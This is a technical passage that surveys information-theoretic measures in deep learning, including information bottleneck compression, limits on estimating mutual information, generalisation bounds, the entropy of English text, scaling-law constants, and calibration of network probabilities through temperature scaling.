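Lorenzen and colleagues, drawing on a review by Geiger, list six studies that observed a compression phase, six that did not and nine with mixed results. Shwartz-Ziv himself co-wrote one of the negative studies, on infinitely wide networks, with Alemi. Because the studies measured different quantities in different networks, the count doesn't show whether compression is typical, but it does rule out the claim that every network compresses.

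### How much information can a sample certify?

Adding noise makes the information finite, but measuring it may still be impossible. In *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (2020), David McAllester and Karl Stratos considered lower bounds that hold with high confidence for any distribution. They proved that such a bound, computed from $N$ samples, can't exceed a value on the order of $\ln N$, however large the true information is.

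A version of the birthday problem shows why. Suppose we have 60,000 samples from a source whose values practically never repeat. Suppose we also pick 180 billion values from this source at random and build a second source that draws from them with equal probability. The second source's entropy is only $\ln(1.8\times 10^{11}) = 25.9$ nats. With at least 99% probability, 60,000 draws from it contain no repeats, and then we can't distinguish them from draws from the first source. A lower bound that is valid for the second source must almost always stay below 25.9 nats, so it must almost always stay below that for the first source too. The limit applies to mutual information because the entropy of a discrete variable is its mutual information with a copy of itself.

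The ceiling in this argument is roughly $2\ln N$ plus a constant, so collecting more data barely raises it. Certifying 1,000 nats this way would take more than $10^{200}$ samples. Any method that gives a much higher lower bound from an ordinary dataset must rely on assumptions about the distribution.

The limit doesn't apply to upper bounds on entropy. A fixed model's cross-entropy on fresh data is an average of surprises, and its expected value is at least the entropy. If the surprises don't vary too much, a moderate sample estimates their average well, even when that average is thousands of nats. We can't certify a high entropy in the same way, because the source may have fewer possible values than it appears to.

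This makes $I[X;Z]$ much harder to measure than $I[Y;Z]$, the other axis of the information plane. With ten classes, $I[Y;Z]$ is at most 2.303 nats, far below the ceiling, and a classifier's cross-entropy gives a usable lower bound on it. $I[X;Z]$ can be far above the ceiling. If the network's noise is known, we can bound $I[X;Z]$ from above by bounding $H[Z]$ with a cross-entropy, which is enough to certify that a representation is compressed. But we cannot certify from samples alone, without further assumptions, that a representation has kept a lot of information about its input.

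### Does compression guarantee generalisation?

Shwartz-Ziv's thesis gives a theoretical argument that compression helps. If a representation has about $e^{I[X;Z]}$ typical values, then learning to predict from it is like filling in a table with that many cells, each of which needs examples. According to the thesis, compressing by one bit therefore helps as much as doubling the training set.

The argument works if the encoder was fixed before anyone saw the training data. Real encoders are learned from those data, so the argument can fail. For example, an encoder could memorise 1,000 training photographs from two equally common classes, then output the correct label, 0 or 1, for each of them and 0 for every other photograph. Its representation has only two values, so it preserves at most 0.693 nats about the input. Its training error is zero, but it is wrong on half of new photographs. *Does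 Compression Imply Generalization?* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes an example of this kind that Hafez-Kolahi and colleagues had constructed.

Kenji Kawaguchi and colleagues repaired the theory in *How Does Information Bottleneck Help Deep Learning?* (2023) by adding a term for what the encoder itself has learned. Leaving out constants and smaller terms, their bound on the gap between the test loss and the training loss is of the order of

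$$\sqrt{\frac{I[X;Z\mid Y] + I[S;\phi]}{n}},$$

where $S$ is the training set, $n$ is its size and $\phi$ is the trained encoder. The first term is the redundant information from the canonical bottleneck. The second measures how much the encoder depends on the particular training examples, and it is large for the encoder that memorised 1,000 photographs. Yang and colleagues call this the first rigorous generalisation guarantee based on the information bottleneck.

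The theorem supports a weaker claim than the one made in 2017. It shows that a network generalises if both terms are small compared with the number of examples. It doesn't show that trained networks meet this condition, or that a network with large terms will do badly. The second term is also hard to control, because the only easy limit on it is the length of a description of the encoder's weights. For 11 million weights of 32 bits each, that is 244 million nats. Dividing by 50,000 training images and taking the square root gives about 70, which is too large to be a useful limit on an error rate, since an error rate can't exceed 1.

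Yang and colleagues looked for a shorter description. Their paper, from October 2026, measures neither $I[X;Z]$ nor $I[S;\phi]$. It measures the prequential regret, which comes from a way of transmitting labels. The sender and receiver both have the images, the untrained network and the training procedure. The sender encodes the first block of labels using the untrained network's probabilities. Both sides then train on that block and use the new network for the next block, and so on. The total cost is the sum of the surprises along the way:

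$$L = \sum_{t}\;\sum_{i \in \text{block } t+1} -\ln q_t(y_i\mid x_i),$$

where $q_t$ is the network trained on the first $t$ blocks. By the end, the receiver has the labels and can also reconstruct the trained network. The regret is $L$ minus the cost of the same labels under the final network, so it can serve as the price of the network itself. Yang and colleagues prove that if the final network fits the training labels almost perfectly, the expected regret is an upper bound on a description length of its parameters. They then derive a generalisation bound from that length.

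On the image datasets CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the correlation between the regret and the generalisation error was above 0.9. Each network in the sum predicts labels that it has not yet trained on, so $L$ adds up held-out losses at a series of training-set sizes. When the final training loss is near zero, the regret is almost equal to $L$. The held-out losses of earlier networks should track the test error of the last one, so the high correlation is not very surprising. The measure is useful because it needs no separate test set, but the correlation is weak evidence that compressing representations causes generalisation.

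*Conjugate Learning Theory* (Qi, 2026) instead gives bounds that depend on the information lost in irreversible layers, the largest possible loss and a generalised conditional entropy of the features given the label. Qi assumes finitely many possible inputs, which keeps the information terms finite.

### Language models

Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Is Forgetting*, revisited the two-phase claim in large language models, which learn to predict the next piece of text, or token. They examined copies of the OLMo2 models saved during training. In the 7- and 32-billion-parameter models, information about the input and the output first rose, then information about the input fell slowly while the prediction loss levelled off. The 1-billion-parameter model went through the first phase but did not compress meaningfully in the second.

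Their estimates use a soft form of binning. They rescaled every activation vector to length one, compared its direction with a set of random reference directions and assigned it partly to each, giving more weight to the closer ones. They then used the entropy of the average assignment, divided by its maximum, in place of $H[Z]$. For $X$ and $Y$ they used short stretches of text before and after a position, in most analyses a single token. So they measured how strongly the softly binned direction of a representation depends on a nearby token or short phrase. They say they don't claim to estimate the entropy of the model's true distribution.

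A representation in a language model depends on all the preceding text. If it depends less on the current token in the second phase, it may depend more on the rest of the context, so the total information about the input need not have fallen. Conklin and colleagues report that better models devote a smaller share of their representations to single tokens and a larger share to phrases of two to four tokens. They also saw two phases when they used these longer phrases as $X$ and $Y$, but information about the output then fell as well.

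They call the ratio $I[Y;Z]/I[X;Z]$ "optimality" and compare the models with the line where it equals one. They acknowledge that this line is generally a looser bound than the true bottleneck curve. Clean merging of the four inputs has a ratio of only $0.368/0.693 = 0.53$, even though no representation can keep as much information about the label with less about the input. A model below the line may therefore already be as compressed as its task allows.

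Across 47 open models, the ratio had a rank correlation of 0.52 with average performance on six benchmarks, while information about the output alone had a correlation of 0.08. The ratio may become a way to compare models that takes little compute, since it requires only ordinary text and one pass through the network. It did not predict how well models follow instructions.

### Recovering the input

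Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi asked a more limited question in *Layer-Wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (October 2026): how well can a layer's input be reconstructed from its output? For each convolutional layer in nine image networks trained on ImageNet, they fitted a linear decoder to reconstruct, from the layer's output, the small input patches that its filters read. Their measure is the share of the patches' variance that the decoder recovers on held-out images. They state that this is not Shannon information. It depends on what a linear decoder can use, and it gives more weight to features that vary a lot.

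Among layers whose filters cover more than one position, recoverability fell from nearly perfect in the first to 0.1–0.4 in the last in seven of the nine networks. Much of this drop comes from the architecture. Recoverability was lower in layers with few outputs relative to the number of directions in which their inputs vary, and it stayed near 1.0 at any depth in layers with enough outputs.

To isolate the effect of training, Spiridonov and colleagues measured how much of the input a linear decoder could recover from each trained layer and from a randomly initialised layer of the same shape. The difference varied between architectures, whereas recoverability would have been consistently lower in the trained layers if training generally made layers discard their input. The researchers then copied single properties of the trained weights into random layers. Copying the directions that the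 weights respond to raised recoverability in 11 of 13 models, while copying the relative strengths of those directions, or how often the units are active, tended to lower it. Training therefore changes layers in ways that have opposite effects on recoverability.

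## How much does held-out loss reveal about unpredictable labels?

The held-out loss, the average cross-entropy on data that the network didn't train on, gives an upper limit on how unpredictable the labels are. The labels may be more predictable than the loss suggests, because a pattern that the network fails to learn raises the loss just as noise does. By contrast, we can't certify from samples alone that a representation keeps a lot of information about its input.

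### An upper bound from fresh data

On a new example from the same source, the expected loss is

$$H_\theta[Y\mid X] = H[Y\mid X] + D\bigl(p(y\mid x)\,\|\,q(y\mid x)\bigr).$$

So the expected loss is an upper bound on the label uncertainty for any classifier, however badly someone designed or trained it.

For example, the classifier that gives probability 0.99 to the likelier label of each of the four inputs has a loss of 0.470, so the label uncertainty is at most 0.470. If we also know that $H[Y] = 0.693$, the input must carry at least 0.223 nats about the label. The true label uncertainty is 0.325 and the input actually carries 0.368 nats, so both bounds are off by the classifier's divergence, about 0.14.

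The classifier's predictions give a bound on label uncertainty only when they are compared with real labels. The average entropy of its predicted probabilities is 0.056, far below the true label uncertainty, because the classifier is overconfident.

Training loss cannot replace held-out loss, because a network can bring it close to zero by memorising the labels. Suppose a network gives probability 0.999 to the one label it saw for each photograph, and a second annotator then labels the same photographs. In the toy problem, the two annotators agree 82% of the time, so the network's loss rises from 0.001 on the first annotator's labels to 1.244 on the second's. The label uncertainty is 0.325 in both cases. The training loss is an upper bound only on the uncertainty within the sample, which is zero when each photograph has a single label.

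### Sampling error

The average loss on a test set estimates the expected loss. The classifier that assigns probability 0.99 has a surprise of 0.010 nine times in ten and 4.605 otherwise, so its surprise has a standard deviation of 1.38. With 10,000 test examples, the standard error is 0.014, and a measured loss of 0.470 gives an upper bound of about 0.493 on the expected loss with 95% confidence. Using this upper bound instead of the measured loss reduces the lower bound on $I[X;Y]$ from 0.223 to 0.200.

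This calculation can fail badly because log loss has no upper limit. Suppose a network's loss is 5,000 nats on one input in 10,000. Those inputs add 0.5 nats to the expected loss, but a test set of 10,000 examples has a 37% chance of containing none of them, in which case neither the measured loss nor its standard error shows the problem.

Mixing a little of the uniform distribution into the predictions solves this problem. With ten classes, we can replace $q$ by $0.99\,q + 0.001$ for every label. This adds at most 0.010 nats to any surprise and caps it at 6.908. The new predictions still sum to one, so their expected loss is also an upper bound on the label uncertainty. With 10,000 test examples, Hoeffding's inequality, which limits the error of an average of bounded quantities, gives 95% confidence that the expected loss is at most 0.085 nats above the measured loss. We have to choose the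 network and the mixture before looking at the test labels, since picking the best of many on the same labels makes the loss look too low.

### Why the loss gives no lower bound

A classifier that always outputs 0.5 has a loss of 0.693 on the four inputs, where the label uncertainty is 0.325. It has the same loss when the labels are coin flips, where the uncertainty is 0.693, and when they follow a perfect rule it hasn't learned, where the uncertainty is zero.

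A better model could expose the rule in the last case, but some rules defeat every practical model. A pseudorandom generator stretches a short random seed into a long string of bits that no efficient algorithm can distinguish from coin flips. Equivalently, no efficient algorithm can predict the next bit noticeably better than chance. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, describe how the software library JAX makes random numbers by encrypting 1, 2, 3 and so on, with the seed as the key. We can turn this into a classification problem by taking the number as the input and the first bit of its encryption as the label. For a fixed key the input determines the label, so the label uncertainty is zero. Yet if the cipher is secure, any network we could train would have a held-out loss of about 0.693. (Nobody has proved that secure generators exist, but modern cryptography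 assumes that they do.)

A lower bound needs another kind of evidence, such as repeated labels. If two annotators label the same input independently, the second is like a network that knows the true probabilities and draws its answer from them. The earlier bound on the error rate of drawn labels then gives

$$H[Y\mid X] \;\ge\; -\ln P(\text{two labels agree}).$$

For the four inputs, the agreement rate is 0.82, which gives a lower bound of 0.198. The true value, 0.325, lies between this bound and the loss of 0.470. The bound fails if annotators copy one another's labels, and it can't be computed if each input occurs only once.

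### Usable information

We can also change what we are trying to measure. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, start from a class $\mathcal V$ of allowed models, such as all linear classifiers, and define the uncertainty as the lowest expected loss in that class:

$$H_{\mathcal V}[Y\mid X] = \inf_{q\in\mathcal V}\mathbb{E}\bigl[-\ln q(Y\mid X)\bigr].$$

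Usable information is the improvement from seeing the input,

$$I_{\mathcal V}[X\to Y] = H_{\mathcal V}[Y] - H_{\mathcal V}[Y\mid X],$$

where $H_{\mathcal V}[Y]$ is the lowest loss of models in the class that ignore the input. Xu and colleagues require that a model may always ignore its input, so the usable information can't be negative. If $\mathcal V$ contains every possible model, these quantities are the ordinary conditional entropy and mutual information. A smaller class can only raise the uncertainty.

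Unlike mutual information, usable information can grow when we process the input. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message whose public key is known. With unlimited computation, anyone could recover the text, so the encrypted and plain versions carry the same mutual information with any label. For a practical language model, the encrypted version has almost no usable information about the label, and decrypting it creates some.

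The same effect occurs with the four inputs, without cryptography. Suppose they lie at four positions on a line, and $\mathcal V$ contains the models that split the line at one point and output one probability on each side.

| Order on the line | $I[X;Y]$ | Lowest loss with one cut | Usable information |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a, c, b, d$ | 0.368 | 0.574 | 0.119 |
| $a, b, c, d$ | 0.368 | 0.325 | 0.368 |

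In the order $a, c, b, d$, the best cut separates one end of the line from the other three inputs. Swapping $b$ and $c$ is reversible and adds no information, but it triples the information these models can use. Xu and colleagues describe such an increase as a violation of the data-processing inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024) describes it better, as processing that makes existing information more usable while the inequality for mutual information still holds.

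Usable information also depends on the direction of prediction. A one-way function is easy to compute and hard to invert, so its input has a lot of usable information about its output, but the output has little about the input.

The held-out loss of any model in the class is an upper bound on $H_{\mathcal V}[Y\mid X]$. The lowest training loss that any model in the class could reach is, on average, a lower bound, because that model is chosen to fit the sample. For simple classes, this training loss converges to $H_{\mathcal V}[Y\mid X]$ as the sample grows. Xu and colleagues prove that, if the log probabilities are bounded, the gap between them is at most four times a measure of the class's flexibility plus a term that shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$. A network that can memorise any labels is too flexible for this guarantee to be useful, since its lowest training loss is near zero whatever the value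 of $H_{\mathcal V}[Y\mid X]$.

### A bottleneck for a chosen decoder

The information bottleneck treats two representations as equally good if each determines the other, even when a linear decoder can read only one of them. *Learning Optimal Representations with the Decodable Information Bottleneck* (Dubois, Kiela and colleagues, 2020) replaced both of its terms with the information that a chosen class of decoders can use.

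The error term is now $-I_{\mathcal V}[Z\to Y]$, which equals the cross-entropy of the best decoder in the class, up to a constant. Dubois and colleagues regard this as the right target, not just a bound, because label information is useless if no available decoder can extract it.

The compression term measures how well decoders in the class can tell apart inputs with the same label. Dubois and colleagues give arbitrary new labels to the examples that share an original label, and measure the usable information that the representation has about these new labels. This is a counterpart of the redundant information $I[X;Z\mid Y]$. In practice, they attach extra decoders that learn random labels for the examples that share an original label, and they train the encoder to make those decoders fail. The encoder and these decoders therefore have opposing objectives, which can make training difficult.

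If no decoder in the class can separate inputs with the same label, none can treat training and test examples of that label differently. Dubois and colleagues prove that every decoder with the lowest training loss also has the lowest achievable test loss in this case. They illustrate this by classifying 200 MNIST digits as odd or even. With an ordinary representation, they could find a decoder that did well on the training digits and badly on new ones, but they found none with their own representation. They also report a strong correlation, across 562 networks, between generalisation and how well the hidden representations prevented decoders from separating inputs with the same label.

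The theorem applies only when the input determines the label, so it doesn't cover the four-input example. Even if clean merging makes $a$ and $b$ indistinguishable, label 1 might occur eight times in ten noisy training examples. The decoder with the lowest training loss would then output 0.8 instead of 0.9, and its test loss would be slightly too high.

### Entropy for a limited computer

Finzi and colleagues limit computing time instead of choosing a class of models. Among all programs that run within a time limit $T$, they pick the one that minimises

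$$|P| + \mathbb{E}\bigl[-\ln P(Y\mid X)\bigr].$$

Here $X$ and $Y$ stand for a whole dataset, and $|P|$ is the length of the program in nats. The second term, evaluated for the chosen program, is the time-bounded entropy, which measures what remains unpredictable within the time limit. The chosen program's length is the epiplexity, which measures the structure that can be extracted within that limit. Including length in the sum prevents a program from scoring well just by storing a table of labels.

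Pseudorandom output has high time-bounded entropy and very low epiplexity. Suppose a generator stretches a 128-bit seed into a million bits. The Shannon entropy of the output is only 89 nats, because the seed determines everything. But Finzi and colleagues prove that its time-bounded entropy for programs running in polynomial time is close to the maximum, which here is about 693,000 nats. Real coin flips would look the same, since they also have high entropy and no structure to learn.

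Nobody can search over all programs, so Finzi and colleagues estimate both quantities from trained networks. Their simpler estimate of epiplexity is the area between a network's loss curve and its final loss, much like the prequential regret of Yang and colleagues. This area provides information that the final loss alone does not, since two datasets with equal noise but very different amounts of structure would have the same final loss. However, the area is not a lower bound on the label uncertainty, because the final loss still depends on how much computing power we use.

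### The entropy of text

A language model is a classifier whose input is the preceding text and whose label is the next token. Its loss on new text is therefore an upper bound on the entropy of the next token given its context. Dividing the total loss on a long text by the number of characters gives a bound per character, which lets us compare models that split text into different tokens.

Claude Shannon made the first estimate of the entropy of English in 1951 by asking people to guess the next letter of a passage. He estimated about 0.7 nats (one bit) per character, compared with 3.3 nats if all 26 letters and the space were equally likely and independent. *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (Zhong, Sivan and colleagues, 2026) reports a loss of 2.56 nats per token for the language model Llama-3.3-70B on 925 stories from Reddit. At three to four characters per token,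 that is 0.64 to 0.85 nats per character, which is consistent with Shannon's estimate.

Zhong and colleagues also calculated an entropy without relying on prediction. They modelled a text as a tree, splitting it at random into at most four parts, then splitting those again until only single tokens remained. Such trees have an entropy of about 2.5 nats per token, close to the model's loss. If a fixed procedure derives each real tree from its text, the entropy of the real trees can't exceed that of the texts, so knowing it would provide the missing lower bound. But the 2.5 figure is for random trees, which match real ones only in the sizes of their parts. Real trees follow clause boundaries more closely, so their entropy may well be lower than 2.5, and the calculation doesn't establish a lower bound for the texts.

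Loss also depends on the amount of context. Shannon thought that predictability levelled off after about 100 characters. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, measured the loss of four models with up to about 10,000 characters of context. On general web text, it was still falling slowly at the end. Three of the models gave almost identical results beyond 1,000 characters, and the fourth, which the researchers had trained themselves on far less data, showed the same pattern. They say these results are consistent with Wolfgang Hilberg's conjecture that the entropy per character eventually falls to zero, though the decline is much slower than shorter contexts suggested. Poetry was less predictable than web text or Wikipedia and seemed to level off. The entropy of English therefore has no single value, because it depends on the kind of text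 and how much of it the reader has seen.

A falling upper bound doesn't prove that the entropy is falling. A model might need thousands of characters to correct its mistakes about a text's style or subject, even if an ideal predictor would need only a few hundred. Scheibner and colleagues therefore also looked for long-range structure without a model, by counting pairs of characters at a fixed distance. The mutual information between the paired characters was tiny but still measurable when they were thousands of characters apart. As they point out, this shows correlation at that distance, which a chain of shorter-range dependencies can produce.

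Agreement between models also suggests that they have reached the true entropy, but it can't prove it. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) measured how loss falls with context length on AI-written children's stories and on Wikipedia articles. Different architectures approached the same curve as the training data grew, which the paper takes as confirmation that the curve is a property of the text. That is plausible, but models that all miss the same patterns would agree too, as they would on pseudorandom bits if none of them could detect the rule that generates the bits.

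Another check is to compare a model's loss with the average entropy of its own predictions. Scheibner and colleagues found that the two nearly matched at long contexts for three of their models, while the entropy was lower than the loss for Qwen3 8B. They note that a match doesn't necessarily mean the model is accurate. In the toy problem, the classifier that always answers 0.5 ignores the input, but its entropy and loss are both 0.693.

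All these bounds require text that the model hasn't seen, because a model that has memorised a page can have a loss below the entropy of the source. Web text is risky because models train on so much of it. Scheibner and colleagues therefore also tested BBC news articles, whose dates make it possible to check text published after training.

### The constant in scaling laws

Larger models trained on more text have lower losses, and researchers often describe the trend with a formula that Hoffmann and colleagues introduced in 2022 for a family of models called Chinchilla:

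$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B}{D^{b}} .$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants fitted to the losses of many training runs. As $N$ and $D$ grow without limit, the loss approaches $E$. Researchers commonly interpret $E$ as the entropy of the text. *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* (2026) does so too, but warns that such limiting values depend on the runs used in the fit.

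This interpretation is exactly right in one simple case. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov, 2026) considers text in which each token depends only on the one before it. A learner that counts pairs of tokens has an expected loss of $E + B/D$ plus smaller terms, where $E$ is the true entropy. No theory guarantees the formula for real language. Barkeshli and colleagues report that it often fits much worse than other methods. They also show that the estimates of the constant and the exponents depend on each other, since leaving out the constant can reduce the fitted exponent by more than half.

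Nobody has trained a model of unlimited size, so $E$ is always an extrapolation, and the data often don't determine it well. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed the original fit and found its confidence intervals implausibly narrow. Intervals that narrow would have required more than 600,000 training runs, but Hoffmann and colleagues probably had fewer than 500.

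Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, showed that equally good fits can make very different predictions. For four published sets of training runs, they looked for constants that matched the data at least as well as those from the standard fitting procedure. They then extrapolated each fit to 300 times the largest amount of computation in the data. The fits' estimates of the computation needed to reach the same loss differed by factors of 14 to 146. Better optimisation usually narrowed the range, but it can't remove the ambiguity entirely. In a synthetic example, two fits within 1% of the best possible score still differed by a factor of 75. These comparisons concern finite scales, while $E$ is the predicted loss at infinite scale.

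In *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026) estimate the entropy of English web pages collected in August 2026. They fitted several families of models together, with one shared constant for the entropy. The best fit was 0.317 nats per byte (nearly the same as per character in English), and values from 0.260 to 0.352 fitted almost as well. They lowered the top of this range to 0.334, the lowest loss any model had achieved on the text, because the entropy can't be higher than that.

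Of these numbers, only 0.334 is an upper bound from held-out loss, subject to sampling error and any overlap with training data. The 0.260 figure assumes that the curve keeps its shape far beyond the largest model. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues call uncertainty about this constant their most important limitation. The constant also varies with the text and the context length. For educational web pages with at most 512 bytes of context, their extrapolated value was 0.411 and the lowest achieved loss was 0.442.

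Even a perfectly measured $E$ would be the limit for only one way of building and training models. Suppose a web page contains a document followed by its cryptographic hash, a string computed from the document by a fixed formula. The hash adds no entropy, because the document determines it. But a language model that does a limited amount of computation per token may never learn to predict the hash, at any size in the fitted family. The model's loss on the hash would then be part of $E$.

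## Can a network's stated probabilities be trusted?

Measuring the held-out loss takes labels, and these are rarely available when a network is in use. The network's own output always is. The softmax entropy is the entropy of the label probabilities that one network outputs for one input:

$$H(q) = \sum_y q(y\mid x)\,\bigl(-\ln q(y\mid x)\bigr).$$

The loss averages the surprises over the labels that actually occur, while softmax entropy averages them over the network's own probabilities. Its formula doesn't use the real labels, so softmax entropy can be too low or too high, and by itself it doesn't give a bound on the label uncertainty. In the toy problem, where the label uncertainty is 0.325, four classifiers compare as follows.

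| Probability given to the likelier label | Average softmax entropy | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.056 | 0.470 |
| 0.90 | 0.325 | 0.325 |
| 0.70 | 0.611 | 0.441 |
| 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.693 |

The first three classifiers are equally accurate, but a user who looked only at softmax entropy would think the labels were almost free of noise with the first and close to coin flips with the third.

### Proper scoring rules

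A loss for probability forecasts is a proper scoring rule if outputting the true probabilities always gives the lowest expected loss. It is strictly proper if every other forecast gives a higher expected loss. Cross-entropy is strictly proper, because its expected value is the entropy of the true distribution $p$ plus a divergence between $p$ and the forecast $q$ that is zero only when $q = p$. The squared error, which forecasters call the Brier score, is also strictly proper.

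Absolute error is not. If label 1 has probability 0.9 and the forecast is $q$, the expected absolute error is

$$0.9\,(1-q) + 0.1\,q = 0.9 - 0.8\,q,$$

which is lowest at $q = 1$. Training on absolute error would therefore produce certainty where a tenth of the labels disagree.

With unlimited data and a network flexible enough to represent any function, minimising cross-entropy yields the true probabilities. With finite data, it instead yields the label frequencies for each input in the training set. If each photograph appears there once, with one label, the network that minimises the loss gives that label probability 1, whatever its true probability.

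Repeated passes over the data let a network approach this minimiser. During the first pass every batch is a fresh sample, so on average its gradient equals the gradient of the expected loss on new data. From the second pass on, this no longer holds, because the network has already adapted to these labels. Once a network classifies all its training examples correctly, it can keep lowering the training loss just by scaling up its logits. With two labels, doubling the logits turns a probability of 0.9 into 0.988 and cuts the surprise of a correct label from 0.105 to 0.012. On new inputs in the toy problem, the same change raises the loss from 0.325 to 0.452.

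### Calibration, and a test for its absence

A network is fully calibrated if its probabilities match the frequencies of the labels. More exactly, take all the inputs for which it outputs the same list of probabilities $q$. Among these inputs, each label $y$ must occur with frequency $q(y)$. The average surprise of their real labels is then

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[-\ln q(Y)\mid \text{output } q\bigr] = \sum_y q(y)\,\bigl(-\ln q(y)\bigr) = H(q).$$

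Averaging both sides over all the outputs shows that a fully calibrated network's expected loss equals its average softmax entropy. A gap between the two on held-out data that is larger than sampling error therefore means the network is miscalibrated. The loss is 0.414 above the entropy for the overconfident classifier that outputs 0.99, and 0.170 below it for the underconfident one that outputs 0.7.

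A classifier's loss can equal its average softmax entropy even when its probabilities are wrong, because errors in opposite directions can cancel. Suppose a classifier gives the likelier label a probability of 0.95 on inputs $a$ and $c$ and 0.788 on $b$ and $d$. Its loss and average softmax entropy are both 0.358, but it is overconfident on half the inputs and underconfident on the rest.

Many papers test a weaker property, confidence calibration, which concerns only the highest probability in each output. Confidence calibration does not guarantee that the average loss equals the average softmax entropy. If a network outputs 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 for three labels that occur with frequencies 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3, its confidence of 0.6 is correct, but its average loss is 1.118 and its softmax entropy is 0.898.

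### Calibrated but uninformative

A classifier that always outputs 0.5 is fully calibrated in the toy problem, since half of all labels are 1. Its output entropy is 0.693 for every input, more than twice the true label uncertainty.

The missing ingredient is visible in a decomposition that Popordanoska, Gruber and colleagues (2023), in *Consistent and Asymptotically Unbiased Estimation of Proper Calibration Errors*, use for every proper scoring rule. Write $Q$ for the network's whole output, the list of label probabilities. For cross-entropy,

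$$\text{expected loss} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,D\bigl(p(y\mid Q)\,\|\,Q\bigr)}_{\text{calibration error}} + \underbrace{H[Y\mid Q]}_{\text{refinement}}.$$

This is the earlier split of the loss, with the output as the representation. The refinement term equals $H[Y\mid X] + I[X;Y\mid Q]$, which is the label uncertainty plus the label information that the output has lost. The classifiers that output 0.99 and 0.7 have calibration errors of 0.144 and 0.116, and both have a refinement term of 0.325. The constant classifier has no calibration error, but its refinement term is 0.693.

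A fully calibrated network's average softmax entropy equals $H[Y\mid Q]$, so it is an upper bound on the label uncertainty. But checking calibration requires labels, and with labels we could measure the loss directly. The bound also holds only on average, and for input $a$ alone the calibrated output of 0.5 is wrong.

### Measuring calibration error

A network rarely outputs exactly the same probabilities twice, so we can't count label frequencies for each output separately. The usual measure is the expected calibration error, or ECE, which sorts $n$ predictions into bins $B_m$ by confidence and compares each bin's accuracy with its average confidence:

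$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

Which classifier in the toy problem is better calibrated depends on the measure. The ECE is 0.09 for the classifier that outputs 0.99 and 0.20 for the one that outputs 0.7. The calibration error in the decomposition is larger for the classifier that outputs 0.99, because log loss penalizes near-certain mistakes heavily.

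ECE also depends on the choice of bins. The classifier that mixes 0.95 and 0.788 has an ECE of 0.081 if the two values fall into different bins and 0.031 if they share one. With unlimited data, fixed bins can make the ECE too low but never too high. With few examples, chance differences between accuracy and confidence can also raise it. In a bin of 25 predictions whose confidence of 0.9 is correct, the two typically differ by about 0.05. Popordanoska and colleagues replace the bins with a weighted average over similar outputs and show that the bias of their estimate shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of examples.

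### Temperature scaling

Small neural networks in 2005 were usually well calibrated. In 2017, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues found in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that larger ones were not. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, a five-layer network from the 1990s had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 4.85%, while a 110-layer ResNet was more accurate but had an ECE of 16.53%. Late in one training run, the error rate on test images fell from 29% to 27% while the log loss on them rose, which means the network was getting better at choosing labels but its probabilities were getting worse. Calibration was also worse in deeper and wider networks and in those trained with less weight decay, though Guo and colleagues did not claim that these were the causes.

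Temperature scaling corrects a network's stated probabilities by dividing all the logits by one number $T$, chosen to minimise the log loss on held-out validation data. It never changes which label is ranked first, so accuracy stays the same. On CIFAR-100 it cut a ResNet's expected calibration error (ECE) to 1.26%. A more flexible correction, which multiplies the logits by a full matrix, has about 10,000 parameters to fit and raised the ECE to 25.49%.

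In the toy problem, $T = 2.09$ turns every 0.99 into 0.9. But one number can't repair every kind of miscalibration, and the loss–entropy gap shows which kind it repairs. Let $z_k$ be the logits and $s = 1/T$. Differentiating the log loss with respect to $s$ gives

$$\frac{d\,\text{loss}}{ds} = \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_k q_k z_k - z_Y\Bigr], \qquad \text{loss} - \text{average softmax entropy} = s\;\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_k q_k z_k - z_Y\Bigr].$$

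At the best temperature, the derivative of the loss is zero, so the loss equals the average softmax entropy on the validation data. Choosing the temperature this way necessarily closes the gap between them, so the gap is no longer a useful test after scaling. For the classifier that mixes 0.95 and 0.788, the gap is already zero before scaling, so the best temperature is 1 and scaling corrects neither error.

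*Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues, 2021) measures label ambiguity with the softmax entropy of networks trained with cross-entropy and, where needed, temperature-scaled. In a test on handwritten digits, some of them deliberately ambiguous, softmax entropy separated the ambiguous digits from the clear ones. It also stayed roughly the same as the training set grew, as it should if it reflects the labels rather than a shortage of data. The paper restricts this use to inputs like the training data, because softmax entropy can take any value on unfamiliar inputs.

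A network that is calibrated on one population of inputs can be miscalibrated on another. *Towards Understanding Variants of Invariant Risk Minimization through the Lens of Calibration* (Yoshida and Naganuma, 2024) compared methods designed to make a network rely on features that predict the label equally well in every environment. The method with a bottleneck penalty on the variance of the extracted features had the most consistent ECE across environments. That is encouraging for compression, but ECE ignores the direction of the error, so a network that is overconfident in one environment and equally underconfident in another would also look consistent.

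### When does minimising the loss give calibration?

Real networks don't reach the lowest possible loss, yet some are well calibrated. Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*, explain this with a weaker condition. For any strictly proper loss, a two-label classifier is perfectly calibrated exactly when no post-processing lowers its expected loss. Post-processing means passing the network's output through a fixed function, such as one that replaces every 0.99 with 0.9.

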